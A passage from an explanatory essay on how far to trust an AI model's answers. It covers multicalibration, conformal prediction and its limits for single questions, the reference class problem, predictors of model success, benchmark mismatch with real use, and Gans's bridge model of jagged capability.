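| Overall accuracy for every answer | 0.139 | 0.186 | 0.236 | 0.166 |
| Original score | 0.233 | 0.359 | 0.294 | 0.382 |
| Corrected without groups | 0.137 | 0.184 | 0.209 | 0.148 |
| Corrected by topic | 0.127 | 0.163 | 0.185 | 0.114 |
| Corrected by reasoning | 0.113 | 0.141 | 0.164 | 0.125 |
| Corrected by both | 0.112 | 0.139 | 0.163 | 0.109 |

Adding the reasoning groups to the topic groups lowered the Brier score by between 4.5% (PopQA) and 15.0% (MMLU-Pro). On all four tests except PopQA, whose questions ask for short facts, the reasoning groups alone did nearly as well as both together, so the way the model reasoned predicted its errors better than the question's topic did.

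The original confidence scores did worse on every test than using the model's overall accuracy as the score for each question. For example, a user who knew only that Qwen3-8B gets 83% of MMLU questions right would have done better to give every answer an 83% chance of being correct than to use the model's own confidence.

Even the best scores were far from accurate in some topics. After correction by both kinds of group, the typical error averaged 10 to 12 points across topics, and in the worst topic it was 17 to 31 points, depending on the test. Some of this error is chance, since the smallest topics probably had only a few dozen test questions.

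The method only requires that features of the written reasoning, such as expressions of doubt, go together with errors. The reasoning does not have to be a true account of how the model reached its answer. Fedorova and colleagues also got smaller improvements without a second model, by measuring the length of the reasoning and counting words such as "perhaps" and "however". But the method requires access to the reasoning, so it is mainly useful to the company that runs the model.

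### Choosing the groups

Someone still has to choose the groups. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues explain that covering every possible group would amount to perfect prediction, which can't be achieved with a limited number of examples. They therefore require calibration only within groups that are large enough and that a computer can identify from the available data. Adding a group can also make the scores less accurate. Fedorova and colleagues construct a case in which one extra group leads the algorithm to merge answers it would otherwise have kept apart.

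Software can take over part of the search. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) corrects the scores of AI judges, models that compare two responses and pick the better one. Its method looks for groups in which the judge's scores are wrong, and it did at least as well as methods that start with a fixed list of groups. But the method can only find groups that its data describe. If the woman never mentions her father's kidney disease, no method can put her question in the group for kidney patients.

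### Labelled answers and changing questions

Each group also needs enough answers that someone has marked right or wrong. Long lists of groups are cheap, but small groups are expensive. In the simplest version of their analysis, Hébert-Johnson and colleagues show that a number of marked examples proportional to

$$\frac{\log |\mathcal{C}|}{\alpha^6\gamma^6}$$

is enough, where |𝒞| is the number of groups and γ is the smallest group's share of all cases. Doubling the number of groups hardly changes this number, but halving the size of the smallest group multiplies it by 64. They go on to improve this bound. Marking answers is also slow in medicine, where it takes an expert to do it. A developer could use another model as the marker, but its mistakes would then go into the scores.

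Finally, the guarantee holds only for questions like those in the marked set. The scores stay accurate if the only change is how often people ask about each listed group. For example, if citations rose from half to nine-tenths of all questions, scores of 98% for capitals and 62% for citations would remain correct. But the guarantee no longer holds if the questions within a group change, for instance because users begin to ask for citations to more obscure papers.

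Fedorova and colleagues measured how much this matters by applying corrections learned on one test to the scores on another. With topic groups alone, corrections learned on MMLU made the scores on PopQA worse, raising the Brier score from 0.382 to 0.468. Grouping by both topic and reasoning lowered it to 0.259, but corrections learned on PopQA itself lowered it to 0.109. Corrections using both kinds of group, learned on any of the other three tests, did worse on PopQA than giving every answer a score of 21%, the model's accuracy there, which has a Brier score of 0.166. Corrections by reasoning alone, learned on TriviaQA, did slightly better than that, at 0.159. Corrections that included reasoning groups still transferred better than those using topic groups alone in all 12 pairings of tests. This may be because hesitant reasoning suggests a wrong answer on any subject.

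The model can change as well as the questions. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) warns that an update may alter both the quality of a model's answers and its calibration. The developer would then need newly marked answers to check whether the model was still right on 75% of the lay-worded dose questions where it gave a score of 75%.

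## Can any method guarantee a reliability figure for one question?

Multicalibration makes confidence scores accurate within groups that someone has listed. The woman would rather have a guarantee for her own question, ideally one that is distribution-free, meaning that it does not rest on assumptions about where the errors fall. Such guarantees exist for averages over many cases, but they are almost worthless for a single case.

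### Guarantees on average

The best-known distribution-free method is conformal prediction, which replaces a single answer with a range that contains the right answer with a chosen probability, such as 95%. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, describe a simple version. Suppose the assistant's answers are daily doses in milligrams and the developer wants to attach a range to each one:

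1. Take some dose questions with known answers that played no part in building the assistant, say 99 of them.
2. For each question, record the error, which is the distance between the assistant's dose and the right one.
3. Sort the errors from smallest to largest. With n questions and an accepted failure rate of α, pick the error at position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up. For 99 questions and a failure rate of 5%, this is the 95th smallest.
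4. Add this error to each new answer, and subtract it, to get the two ends of the range.

If the 95th smallest error is 300 mg, an answer of 2,000 mg becomes a range from 1,700 to 2,300 mg. The method works because the error on a new question from the same pool is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has a 95% chance of being among the smallest 95. This is true however the assistant works, but a poor assistant gets wide ranges.

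Let X be a question, Y its right answer and C(X) the range. The method guarantees coverage on average:

$$P\big(Y \in C(X)\big) \ge 1-\alpha$$

The woman wants coverage at her own question x:

$$P\big(Y \in C(X) \mid X = x\big) \ge 1-\alpha$$

Barber and colleagues illustrate the difference with a doctor who gives each patient a range for how far a drug will lower their blood pressure. The ranges could be right for 95% of all patients but wrong for every patient under 25, as long as they were right for more than 95% of the others. The assistant's ranges could likewise be wrong for every patient with damaged kidneys.

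### Why one input is not enough

Vladimir Vovk in 2012, and Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman in 2014, proved that no method can usefully provide the second guarantee. A method that provides it for every possible distribution must give ranges that are infinitely long on average at almost every input that has no chance of coming up twice. In *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, Vovk advised aiming for approximate validity when there is enough data.

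To check a 95% guarantee for one input, someone would have to count the failures across many cases with that exact input. An input that occurs once gives only one outcome, which is too few to estimate a failure rate. If an input never occurred in the data, its right answer could be completely different from the right answers for similar inputs, and no amount of data about other inputs can rule this out. A method that has to work in every possible situation must therefore allow for any answer to that input.

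The dose in the woman's question is either right or wrong. If the chance that it is right is 75%, a method with a 95% guarantee can usually only return "right or wrong". Barber (2020), in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?*, therefore asked for something more useful, an interval for the probability itself. The interval only had to contain the true probability 95% of the time on average, not at each input.

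Even this fails. One assistant could have a 75% chance of being right on every question, while another is certain to be right on three-quarters of questions and certain to be wrong on the rest, with no pattern to the errors. If no question comes up twice, both assistants produce the same kind of record, with about 75% right in any large class. For the second assistant the true probabilities are 1 and 0, so a valid interval has to include one of those values. Since no method can tell the assistants apart, it must give equally wide intervals for the first. At 95% confidence, those intervals would have to include 0 at least 80% of the time and 1 at least 93% of the time.

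Barber also proved how wide the intervals must be. Suppose every question has the same probability p of a right answer, and let t be the smaller of p and 1 − p. For α below one half, the average width is at least

$$1-\frac{\alpha}{2t} \ \text{ if } t > \alpha, \qquad \frac{t}{2\alpha} \ \text{ if } t \le \alpha$$

At 95% confidence, this gives the following minimum widths.

| True probability of a right answer | Minimum average width of the interval |
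|---|---|
| 50% | 95 points |
| 75% | 90 points |
| 93% | 64 points |
| 99% | 10 points |

The formula does not include the number of marked answers, so a larger test would not help. The guarantee is informative only when the assistant is almost always right.

These theorems are about inputs that never repeat. Strictly speaking, written questions can repeat, because the number of short texts is finite and people do ask some questions in identical words. But hardly anyone else will send the woman's exact message, with her father's age, his medicines and her own wording.

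A provider can run the same prompt through an AI system a thousand times, which no one can do with a patient. These runs give even a unique question a frequency of right answers, as the ten runs of the car wash question did. But counting the right answers requires knowing the right answer, and a user who already knows the right dose doesn't need to know how far to trust the assistant.

Assumptions offer another way out. If accuracy changes only gradually from one question to a similar one, a statistician can estimate it from neighbouring questions. Barber gives the rate at which such estimates improve. With n cases described by d features, and under a basic smoothness assumption, the typical error shrinks in proportion to

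$$n^{-1/(2+d)}$$

Halving the error takes eight times as much data with one feature and 4,096 times as much with ten. The assumption also fits jagged capability poorly. If the assistant's accuracy drops suddenly once a patient's kidneys are damaged, the neighbouring questions about healthy patients will mislead the statistician.

### Guarantees for groups

Barber and colleagues looked for a compromise, such as requiring the ranges to be right 95% of the time within every group that makes up at least a tenth of all cases. Ranges that are right 99.5% of the time overall would meet this requirement, because even if all the failures fell within one tenth of the cases, only 5% of that tenth would be failures. These ranges would be much wider, though, and Barber and colleagues prove that no method can do essentially better. The requirement is too demanding because "every group" includes groups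 that nobody would care about, such as a collection of unrelated inputs on which the ranges happen to fail. Kyburg's artificial class caused trouble for Reichenbach's rule in much the same way.

Useful guarantees are possible if someone chooses the groups beforehand. The developer can run the method separately in each group if the groups don't overlap. If they do overlap, Barber and colleagues work out the error limit for every group that contains the case and use the largest. If the limit is 500 mg for kidney patients and 400 mg for lay-worded questions, the woman's range extends 500 mg either way. The guarantee then holds on average within each group, but it may not hold for lay-worded questions about kidney patients unless someone lists those as a group too.

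Small groups remain a problem. With only ten kidney questions, step 3 requires the 11th smallest error, which does not exist, so the range is infinite. A finite 95% range requires at least 19 questions in the group.

The list of groups must not be too flexible either. Barber and colleagues measure flexibility by the VC dimension, the largest number of cases that the groups can divide in every possible way. If the VC dimension is far smaller than the number of cases multiplied by the smallest group's share, the ranges are nearly as narrow as ranges of this type can be. If it is more than about twice the number of cases, the developer can do no better than the 99.5% trick. One promising choice is to define each group as all the patients within some distance of a given patient. With ten features, the VC dimension of these groups is only 11. This comes close to a guarantee for "patients like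 my father", but someone still has to decide how to measure distance, which was also the difficulty with Buijsman's proposal.

Statisticians are still looking for guarantees stronger than one that holds only on average. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) is part of this work, and it treats the impossibility results as a fundamental limit.

### Dawid on individual risk

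If no data can reveal the probability for a single case, perhaps that probability doesn't exist. The statistician Philip Dawid took up this doubt in 2017, and *Reconciling Heterogeneous Effects in Causal Inference* (Chang, Diana and Tolbert, 2024) describes his two ways of thinking about individual risk.

The usual way to assign a risk to an individual is to use the rate for a group. A doctor picks some characteristics, treats a patient, Sam, as interchangeable with everyone who shares them, and gives Sam the group's rate. Dawid accepts that this is very helpful in practice, but he doubts that it can provide an unassailable definition of individual risk, because of the reference class problem.

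The other way starts with a forecast for each individual, from any source, and tests the forecasts against the outcomes in groups. Dawid found that if two sets of forecasts both pass every such test that the available information allows, the two sets must agree in the long run. Group frequencies would then almost determine the individual figures, although nobody observes an individual probability.

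Chang and colleagues regard this as a solution to the reference class problem, but that is too optimistic for a user, because the agreement holds only in the limit of infinite data. With limited data, as they acknowledge, several sets of forecasts can be equally accurate and still differ. They cite a 2012 comparison of three validated heart disease risk scores that doctors use to decide who should take aspirin. For at least 60% of the patients who might receive aspirin, the recommendation depended on which score the doctor used.

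### When two predictors disagree

Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale*, determine how much of Dawid's agreement still holds with limited data. They separate the problem of forecasting for one individual from what they call the problem at scale, where two predictors match the outcomes equally well in every class anyone has checked but often make very different forecasts. They argue that statistics can largely solve the problem at scale, although the problem for one individual remains.

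They treat the cases where the predictors disagree as another reference class and test the predictors on it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a provider has two predictors of whether the assistant's answers are right, and that both look accurate on dose questions and on lay-worded questions. On 1,000 of 10,000 logged questions, predictor A gives a 90% chance that the answer is right and predictor B gives 60%. Experts check those 1,000 answers and find that 720 (72%) are right, with a 95% Wilson interval from 69% to 75%. A was 18 points too high and B was 12 points too low, so the provider changes both forecasts to 72% for these questions.

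The two predictors were 30 points apart, so whatever the result, at least one had to be wrong by 15 points or more. If 88% of the answers had been right, A would have needed no correction, but B would have needed a large one. The corrections also make the predictors more accurate. On these 1,000 questions, they reduce the mean squared error by 0.18², or 0.0324, for A and by 0.12², or 0.0144, for B.

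The general argument takes only a few steps. Suppose two predictors differ by more than ε on at least a share ε of all cases. Divide those cases into the ones where A is higher and the ones where B is higher. At least one of these two classes contains a share of ε/2 or more. Within it, the predictors' averages differ by more than ε, so one of them must be more than ε/2 away from the true rate. Correcting that predictor lowers its squared error over all cases by at least

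$$\frac{\varepsilon}{2}\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{2}\right)^2 = \frac{\varepsilon^3}{8}$$

As with multicalibration, the corrections have to stop because squared error cannot fall below zero. If neither predictor starts with a squared error above E, there can be at most

$$\frac{2E}{\varepsilon^3/8} = \frac{16E}{\varepsilon^3}$$

of them. With E = 0.1 and ε = 0.05, the limit is 12,800. Roth and Tolbert leave out constant factors and give 800 rounds for the same values, which a computer can run in seconds. On the same rough reckoning, about 34,000 marked cases are enough for 95% confidence. At the end, the two predictors differ by more than five points on at most 5% of cases.

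The 34,000 does not grow with the amount of detail describing each case, whereas smoothing over similar questions needs vastly more data as features are added. Roth and Tolbert's procedure needs less data because it estimates rates only in large classes and guarantees only that the predictors will agree, not that they will be right about each question. Two predictors that give every answer 93% already agree, so the procedure would leave them unchanged. The 72% figure also need not be right for each of the 1,000 questions, since the assistant could be right 96% of the time on 500 of them and 48% of the time on the other 500. The guarantee also allows an exception for 5% of cases. The kidney questions made up only a thousandth of the medical test, so the predictors could end up disagreeing about every one of them.

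Roth and Tolbert also reject Buchholz's suggestion that neural networks can overcome some instances of the reference class problem. Equally accurate networks often make different predictions, and Roth and Tolbert consider this strong evidence against the suggestion.

Their examples concern people, such as patients who may return to hospital and prisoners who may reoffend. Extending the result to an AI's answers is mathematically valid, because the proof needs only a yes-or-no outcome and cases drawn from one pool. Its conditions are harder to meet in practice, because a provider seldom learns which answers were wrong, whereas a hospital finds out within weeks which patients came back. If a pharmacist needed five minutes to check each answer, 34,000 answers would take about 2,800 hours.

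### Forecasting success on single questions

Researchers have begun to build predictors of this kind. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) presents 18 scales for what a question demands, such as logical reasoning, knowledge of a field or an understanding of other people's beliefs. A language model rated 16,108 questions on each scale, from 0 to 5 or above, and the researchers added a 19th number for how hard the answer is to guess. For each of 15 language models, they then trained a simple predictor to forecast from these 19 numbers whether the model would answer correctly.

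They compared it with two predictors that used the question's text. One was a fine-tuned version of the language model Llama, and the other used numerical summaries of the words. The first figure in the table is the AUC, averaged over the 15 models with more weight on the accurate ones. The figure in brackets is the average gap between the forecast probabilities and the observed success rates, in percentage points.

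| Predictor | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand scales | 0.84 (1) | 0.81 (2) | 0.75 (4) |
| Fine-tuned Llama | 0.84 (4) | 0.79 (8) | 0.69 (12) |
| Word summaries | 0.81 (3) | 0.74 (5) | 0.48 (11) |

Assigning every question the model's overall accuracy gives an AUC of 0.5, because it doesn't distinguish between questions. The predictors based on word summaries and demand scales both scored far higher on familiar tasks. On benchmarks not used in training, the word-summary predictor did no better than guessing, while the demand-scale predictor still did fairly well.

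Its forecasts worsened more on new benchmarks for models that reason at length before answering. Its AUC for GPT-4o fell from 0.88 on familiar tasks to 0.83 on new benchmarks, but for o1, an early reasoning model, it fell from 0.85 to 0.71. Zhou and colleagues think forecasts get worse on new benchmarks mainly because their collection covered too few of the possible combinations of demands, and they add that it had few questions hard enough to challenge the strongest models. The leading models of 2026 also reason before answering and are much stronger than o1, so 0.71 may be the better guide to how well the method would work on them.

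Microsoft, one of the institutions behind the research, says in its summary, *ADeLe*, that the method predicts performance on new tasks with about 88% accuracy for models such as GPT-4o. The preprint reports a similar number, an AUC of 0.88 for GPT-4o on familiar tasks. If the 88% is that AUC, it does not mean that 88% of the forecasts were right.

The demand scales still require a reference class. Two questions with the same 19 numbers get the same forecast, even if one is about kidneys and the other about skin, so each combination of numbers works as a class. The AUC may also make the method look better than it is, because the questions came from 20 benchmarks of very different difficulty. Telling an easy benchmark's questions from a hard one's is easier than predicting which of 200 lay-worded dose questions the assistant will get wrong.

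*PredictaBoard* (2025) scores a language model together with a predictor of that model's success, on both familiar and unfamiliar questions. A developer can improve the score with a better predictor or with a model whose errors are easier to predict. A user who wants to know when to believe an answer could be better off with a slightly less accurate model if its errors are predictable.

*LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) reports that simple formulas can predict a model's success in mathematics and programming from its internal numbers after it has read a question but before it writes anything. Asking a model to predict its own success is less reliable. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families estimated their chances of success on 1,140 programming tasks before attempting them, and all were overconfident. The Claude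 models seemed to improve from one version to the next, but the others showed no trend.

Predictors also depend on how their makers measure success. *Cross-lingual Calibration of Pre-Generation Success Probes for Multilingual LLM Routing* (2026) measures it as the share of five answers that are right, for each mathematics problem in each language. This measure is coarse, since a model with a 70% chance of success would get all five right about one time in six and look perfect. The same model can also have a different chance of success on a translation of the same problem, so language is one more way of sorting questions into classes.

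### What a provider can establish

Suppose predictor A gives the assistant's answer about the painkiller a 90% chance of being right, predictor B gives it 60%, and the woman later learns that the dose was right. This favours A by only three to two, the ratio of 90% to 60%. If the dose was wrong, the evidence favours B by four to one, the ratio of 40% to 10%. Neither result would show that either predictor was unreliable. The experts found that both were unreliable by checking 1,000 answers, and no single result could have shown this.

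A provider with a large log can draw a random sample of real conversations, pay experts to check the answers, and measure the success rate in any class with enough cases. Unlike exam scores, these figures would measure reliability on the questions people actually ask. The provider can also use information the woman never sees, such as the model's internal numbers, and test whether it improves the forecasts.

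After this work, the provider could truthfully tell her that about 72% of recent answers with a score of 72% were right, and that the same was true in each large group it had checked. If someone proposed a rival predictor that often gave different scores, the provider could test both on the cases where they disagreed and correct whichever was wrong. But if the rival differed only on patients as unusual as her father, the log might hold too few of them to refute it.

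## Which figure should a user adopt who cannot tell where the question falls?

A provider with a large log can measure success rates for whole groups of questions, but a user has to decide how confident to be in a single answer. She is often a blind user, who knows a system's overall accuracy but not its local reliability. Even if she has a table of success rates, she may not know which row applies to her question.

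The drug-safety assistant from the junior doctor's example is right 95% of the time overall, but only 60% of the time on the tenth of the test questions that depend on the patient's kidneys, and 98.9% on the rest. A man asks it whether his 80-year-old mother can safely take a new medicine. He has seen these rates, but he doesn't know whether the answer depends on her kidneys. Because kidneys often weaken with age, he puts the chance that it does at 30%. (All these numbers are invented.) He has five options.

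| Option | Credence in the answer | When it makes sense |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 95% | His question is like a random draw from the test |
| Average weighted by the chance of each class | 87% | He can roughly judge how likely each class is |
| Lowest plausible class rate | 60% | He has reason to expect the worst class |
| A range | 60% to 98.9%, or narrower | He can judge the chances only within limits, or not at all |
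| Suspending judgement | None | He has almost nothing to go on and can wait |

The weighted average multiplies each class's accuracy by the chance that the question is in that class:

$$0.3 \times 0.60 + 0.7 \times 0.989 \approx 0.87$$

If the 30% is right, 0.87 is the calibrated figure. Among 10,000 people in the man's position, 3,000 would have a question in the weak class and get 1,800 right answers, while the other 7,000 would get about 6,923. That makes 8,723 right answers, or 87%. A credence of 0.87 in every answer would have a mean squared error of 0.111, compared with 0.117 for 0.95 and 0.186 for 0.60. The most cautious figure is much less accurate than the overall one.

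The 30% also comes from a reference class. The man was thinking of people in their eighties, but he could have thought of women, or of people starting a new medicine. The result doesn't depend heavily on his choice, though. If the true chance were 40%, the average would be 83%, so an error of ten points in the weight moves the credence by only about four points.

### When overall accuracy is the right credence

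The weighted average equals the overall accuracy of 95% if the man gives the weak class a 10% chance, which is its share of the test. Overall accuracy is therefore the right credence when a question is like a random draw from the tested population. Otherwise, with two classes, the error from using it is the difference between the weak class's probability and its share of the test, multiplied by the difference in accuracy between the classes. For the man, that is 20% of 38.9 points, or about 8 points. The error is small if the test has roughly the right mix of questions, or if the system is about equally accurate on all of them.

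Health benchmarks probably don't have the right mix of questions. Rajkomar, Sudarshan and colleagues (*The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation*, 2026) sorted 18,707 consumer questions from six public benchmarks and compared them with the reasons Americans visit a doctor's office.

| | Benchmark questions | Visits to doctors' offices |
|---|---|---|
| Chronic conditions | 5.5% | 39% |
| Preventive care | 2.7% | 23% |
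| New symptoms | 24.2% | 24% |

Only 4.6% of the questions explicitly concerned someone over 65, and 92% consisted of a single message. GPT-5.2 sorted the questions, and two physicians who reviewed a sample of 80 found 97% of its labels reasonable.

Suppose an assistant were right on 80% of questions about chronic conditions and 95% of all others. It would score 94% with the benchmarks' share of chronic questions and 89% with the doctors' share. Rajkomar and colleagues argue only that the benchmarks provide too little evidence to tell whether models do worse on the neglected subjects, and they did not measure accuracy themselves.

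Doctor visits are also an imperfect guide to what people ask a chatbot. Rajkomar and colleagues cite an analysis of over 500,000 health conversations with Microsoft Copilot, nearly 20% of which were about the user's own symptoms or managing a condition. Symptom checking and chronic care together make up about 30% of the benchmark questions. Compared with the Copilot conversations, the benchmarks may have too many such questions rather than too few, although the categories don't match exactly.

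The mismatch extends beyond medicine. *LLM Benchmark-User Need Misalignment for Climate Change* (2026) found that climate benchmarks focus on science and looking up facts, while people who ask chatbots about climate change want broader, more practical knowledge.

A developer could rebuild a benchmark to match real use, but use differs between populations. United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* puts practical guidance, such as tutoring and personal advice, at about 29% of ChatGPT use. In *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026), the share is 14.7%. Some of this gap may arise because the Australian conversations come from WildChat, a public collection whose contributors may not be typical. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* leaves out business accounts and OpenAI's coding tool, so it probably understates business and technical use.

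The categories can hide differences too. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026) analysed 202,590 conversations donated by 1,252 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. It found local needs, including religion, translation and earning money online, that a fixed list of topics puts under generic headings. The mix of uses also changes over time. According to United Nations University, seeking information grew from 14% to 24% of ChatGPT use, so a benchmark that matched users' questions at the start of that period would not match them by the end.

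Even a test with the right questions may not measure what happens in a conversation. Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025), in *ChatBench*, gave people 396 questions from a standard benchmark and had them talk to a model to find the answers. The model's accuracy when tested alone did not predict how accurate people were when using it, with significant differences in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Part of that gap reflects what people did with the model's answers rather than a drop in its reliability.

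Even a benchmark that perfectly matched the questions all users ask would leave out what the man knows about his own question, such as his mother's age.

### Gans's bridge

*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) offers a theoretical reason why a user who cannot tell where a question falls may meet more errors than a benchmark suggests. In the model, questions sit on a line, with similar ones close together. The right answer to each question is a number that drifts randomly up or down along the line (Brownian motion). The AI has the right answers at scattered points, and it guesses the answers between two of these points by drawing a straight line from one known answer to the other.

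If the question is at x and the nearest known points are at a and b, the expected squared error is

$$\sigma^2(x) = \frac{(x-a)(b-x)}{b-a}$$

The error is zero at the known points and largest halfway between them. In the middle of a gap of length 2 it is 0.5, and in the middle of a gap of length 8 it is 2. Averaged over a whole gap, it is one-sixth of the gap's length.

Gans compares the known points to the pylons of a bridge. Suppose the bridge alternates between spans of 2 metres and 8 metres. An engineer with a list of spans would report an average of 5 metres. But someone crossing the bridge spends 20% of the way on short spans and 80% on long ones, so the average span under her feet is

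$$0.2 \times 2 + 0.8 \times 8 = 6.8 \text{ metres}$$

Statisticians call this the inspection paradox. If she considers the bridge safe only when its spans average less than 6 metres, the engineer's figure will mislead her. A benchmark that includes one question from each gap has the same flaw as the engineer's figure.

To find when a blind user should rely on the AI, Gans sets the value of using it on a question at

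$$1 - \frac{\sigma^2(x)}{q}$$

where 0 is the value of managing without it. The symbol q stands for the squared error at which the AI stops being worth using. It is large when mistakes are cheap or easy to catch, and small when they are serious. The symbol λ stands for the number of known points per unit of length, so the average gap is 1/λ. If the known points fall at random, a randomly placed question lands in a gap of average length 2/λ. Dividing by six gives the average error, and the blind user should rely on the AI only if

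$$q \ge \frac{1}{3\lambda}$$

With one known point every 5 units on average, λ is 0.2 and the threshold is about 1.67. Someone who used the average gap of 5 would calculate a threshold of 0.83. A user with q = 1.2 would then adopt the system and be worse off on average.

The threshold concerns the size of errors and whether to use a system, so it isn't a credence. But a user's credence depends on the same kind of average, which is how often the system is right on the questions people ask it. That can differ from its average over a list of subjects.

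### More knowledge, or knowledge in the right places

In the model, scaling up an AI adds known points. If a developer doubles their density and every gap shrinks by half, the bridge has spans of 1 and 4 metres. The average span falls from 5 metres to 2.5, and the average the walker experiences falls from 6.8 to 3.4. She is much safer, and a limit of 6 metres no longer rules out the bridge. But the long spans are still four times as long as the short ones and still make up 80% of her walk, because nothing directs the new points to the widest gaps.

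A developer who knew where those gaps were could do nearly as well with far fewer additions. Adding one pylon in the middle of each 8-metre span would leave spans of 2, 4 and 4 metres and cut the experienced average to 3.6. Splitting the short spans instead would cut it only to 6.6. The engineer's average would be 3.3 metres in both cases, so a benchmark of this kind would give the two improvements the same score. The Straits Times column on the model, *How can we tell good AI from bad?*, notes that AI firms have mostly tried to make every plank sturdier and suggests working on the wobbliest ones.

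Users can also benefit without any change to the AI if they can see how large its error is likely to be on each question, because they can then use it only where the expected error is small enough. When q is exactly at the threshold, a user who can't see the expected error gains nothing on average from the AI. By Gans's formula, a user who could see it would use the AI for about 60% of questions and get about a third of the value of a system that never erred. The benefit of seeing the expected error shrinks as the AI improves, because fewer questions are worth avoiding.

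Without such a signal, users must learn where the AI works by checking its answers. Gans considers a user who always checks the kind of question she is least sure about. After enough checks, her greatest remaining uncertainty is at most proportional to

$$\frac{\gamma_t}{t}$$

where t is the number of checks and γ_t is the most that t checks could teach her about the AI's reliability. This ceiling falls slowly when questions differ in many ways. Under one standard assumption about how reliability varies between similar questions, halving it takes about four times as many checks if questions differ along one dimension, but about 2,000 times as many if they differ along ten.

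The result puts a ceiling on this user's uncertainty, which guarantees a minimum speed of learning. Gans calls it a speed limit on learning, but it is weaker than that because it doesn't rule out learning faster. Learning is still difficult in practice because users rarely find out whether an answer was right.

### How far the model applies

Real questions vary along more than one dimension. Gans shows that the basic effect still holds with more dimensions, where regions around the known points replace the gaps on a line and a random question is more likely to land in a large region. How much this raises the average error depends on the details, so the threshold may not carry over.

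The known points need not fall at random either. For any pattern of gaps on a line, the experienced average is the ordinary average multiplied by

$$1 + \mathrm{CV}^2$$

where CV, the coefficient of variation, is the standard deviation of the gap lengths divided by their mean. For the bridge, CV is 3/5 and the multiplier is 1.36, which turns 5 metres into 6.8. The multiplier is 1 for evenly spaced points, 2 for random ones, and can be much higher if a few gaps are enormous.

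The assumption that questions arrive evenly along the line is more doubtful. People ask some questions far more often than others, and common subjects also tend to have the most training text. If the walker spent 80% of her time on the short spans, her experienced average would be 3.2 metres, below the engineer's 5. The benchmark would then overstate the errors she met. Nothing in the model suggests that this happens less often than the reverse.

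It also isn't clear that benchmarks sample one question per gap. Their makers choose subjects without knowing where an AI's gaps are. If they draw questions at random from those that users ask, as Gans recommends, long gaps appear in the test as often as in use, and the bias disappears. Gans's model therefore doesn't justify halving every reported success rate or doubling every error rate. A user who can't tell where a question falls should ask how the developer chose the test questions before lowering a published figure.

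### A range or a cautious figure

The weakest part of the man's 87% is his guess of 30%. Someone with an imprecise credence holds a range of values instead of one, much as the woman got 69% to 80% from Kyburg's rules. If the man can say only that the chance of the question being in the weak class is between 10% and 50%, his range for the answer being correct is 79% to 95%. If he has no idea of that chance, his range is 60% to 98.9%.

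A range shows how far the man's credence could move once he learns which class his question belongs to, and a single figure does not. Suppose a different assistant were right 87% of the time on every kind of question. His credence in its answer would also be 0.87, but learning about his mother's kidneys would not change it. With his actual assistant, a blood test could move his credence to about 0.60 or 0.99, so the test is worth more to him. He can know this and still hold a single credence, as long as he remembers which classes went into the average.

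He certainly should remember them if he asks several questions. Suppose he asks ten questions about his mother's medicines, and that all ten belong to the weak class if her kidneys are damaged and none do otherwise. Treating the answers as ten independent chances of 87% gives a probability of about 26% that all are right. The correct figure, if errors are independent within each class, is

$$0.3 \times 0.60^{10} + 0.7 \times 0.989^{10} \approx 0.63$$

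The errors tend to cluster, so the user will probably get either no wrong answers or several. The 87% average is right for each answer on its own, but it can't be multiplied across answers to find the chance that all of them are correct.

A user who adopts a range also needs a rule for turning it into a decision. One cautious rule is to rely on an answer only if the lowest class rate in the range would justify doing so, but this can discard many useful answers.

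Suppose people in the man's position gain one unit from each right answer they rely on and lose four from each wrong one. Relying on an answer is then worthwhile if the chance that it is right exceeds 80%. With a credence of 0.87, all 10,000 people rely on the assistant and gain 8,723 units but lose 5,108, for a net gain of 3,615. With a credence of 0.60, they discard every answer and gain nothing. If they lose ten units from each wrong answer instead, the threshold rises to about 91%. With a credence of 0.95, they would then rely on the assistant and lose about 4,000 units overall, while with 0.87 they would correctly discard its answers.

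Adopting 87% doesn't make a user reckless, because at that figure relying on the answer is worthwhile only if an error would do less than 6.8 times as much harm as a right answer would do good. Someone who lowers the credence to 60% because mistakes are serious, and then demands a high credence before relying on the answer for the same reason, has counted the stakes twice.

A philosophical objection to ranges uses pairs of bets. Suppose the man's range is 60% to 98.9%, and somebody offers him two bets:

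- He wins $1 if the answer is right and loses $2 if it is wrong.
- He loses $0.90 if the answer is right and wins $2.20 if it is wrong.

At 60% the first bet looks bad, and at 98.9% the second does, so under the cautious rule he should refuse each one. Together they would have paid him 10 cents if the answer was right and 20 cents if it was wrong. A defender of ranges can reply that someone who knows both offers are coming should judge them as a pair. This answers the example, but the rule can still go wrong when decisions come one at a time.

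Using the lowest class rate also runs into the problem of Kyburg's artificial class of wrong answers, because there is no agreed rule for deciding which classes are too contrived to count as "plausible". A low figure is easier to defend when the user has a specific reason to expect the bad case, for example if a doctor has mentioned the mother's kidneys. But then the user should put more weight on the weak class, which will lower the weighted average anyway.

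Caution can also prevent users from learning that an AI has improved. Gans describes users who rely on an AI, and check its answers, only where they are confident that it is safe. If an update improves the AI on other kinds of question, they may never discover it. Gans assumes that updates never make an AI worse at anything, which is optimistic, but the problem doesn't depend on that assumption, because people who ignore every answer on a subject can't find out that the answers have become good.

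Suspending judgement goes further than adopting a wide range, because it means having no view on how likely the answer is to be right. It also differs from a credence of 0.5, which treats a right answer and a wrong one as equally likely. Suspending judgement is reasonable when the man has no relevant rates at all and can easily wait for a pharmacist. But once he knows that even the weak class has a success rate of 60%, he would be ignoring evidence. And if he can't wait, he will in effect be judging the answer whether he gives his mother the medicine or withholds it.

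The weighted average is the best default for a single figure if the user can say roughly how likely the question is to belong to each class. A range is more honest when she can't, as long as its limits come from what she knows about the classes and not just from the worst rate anyone has recorded.

### What published documentation could supply

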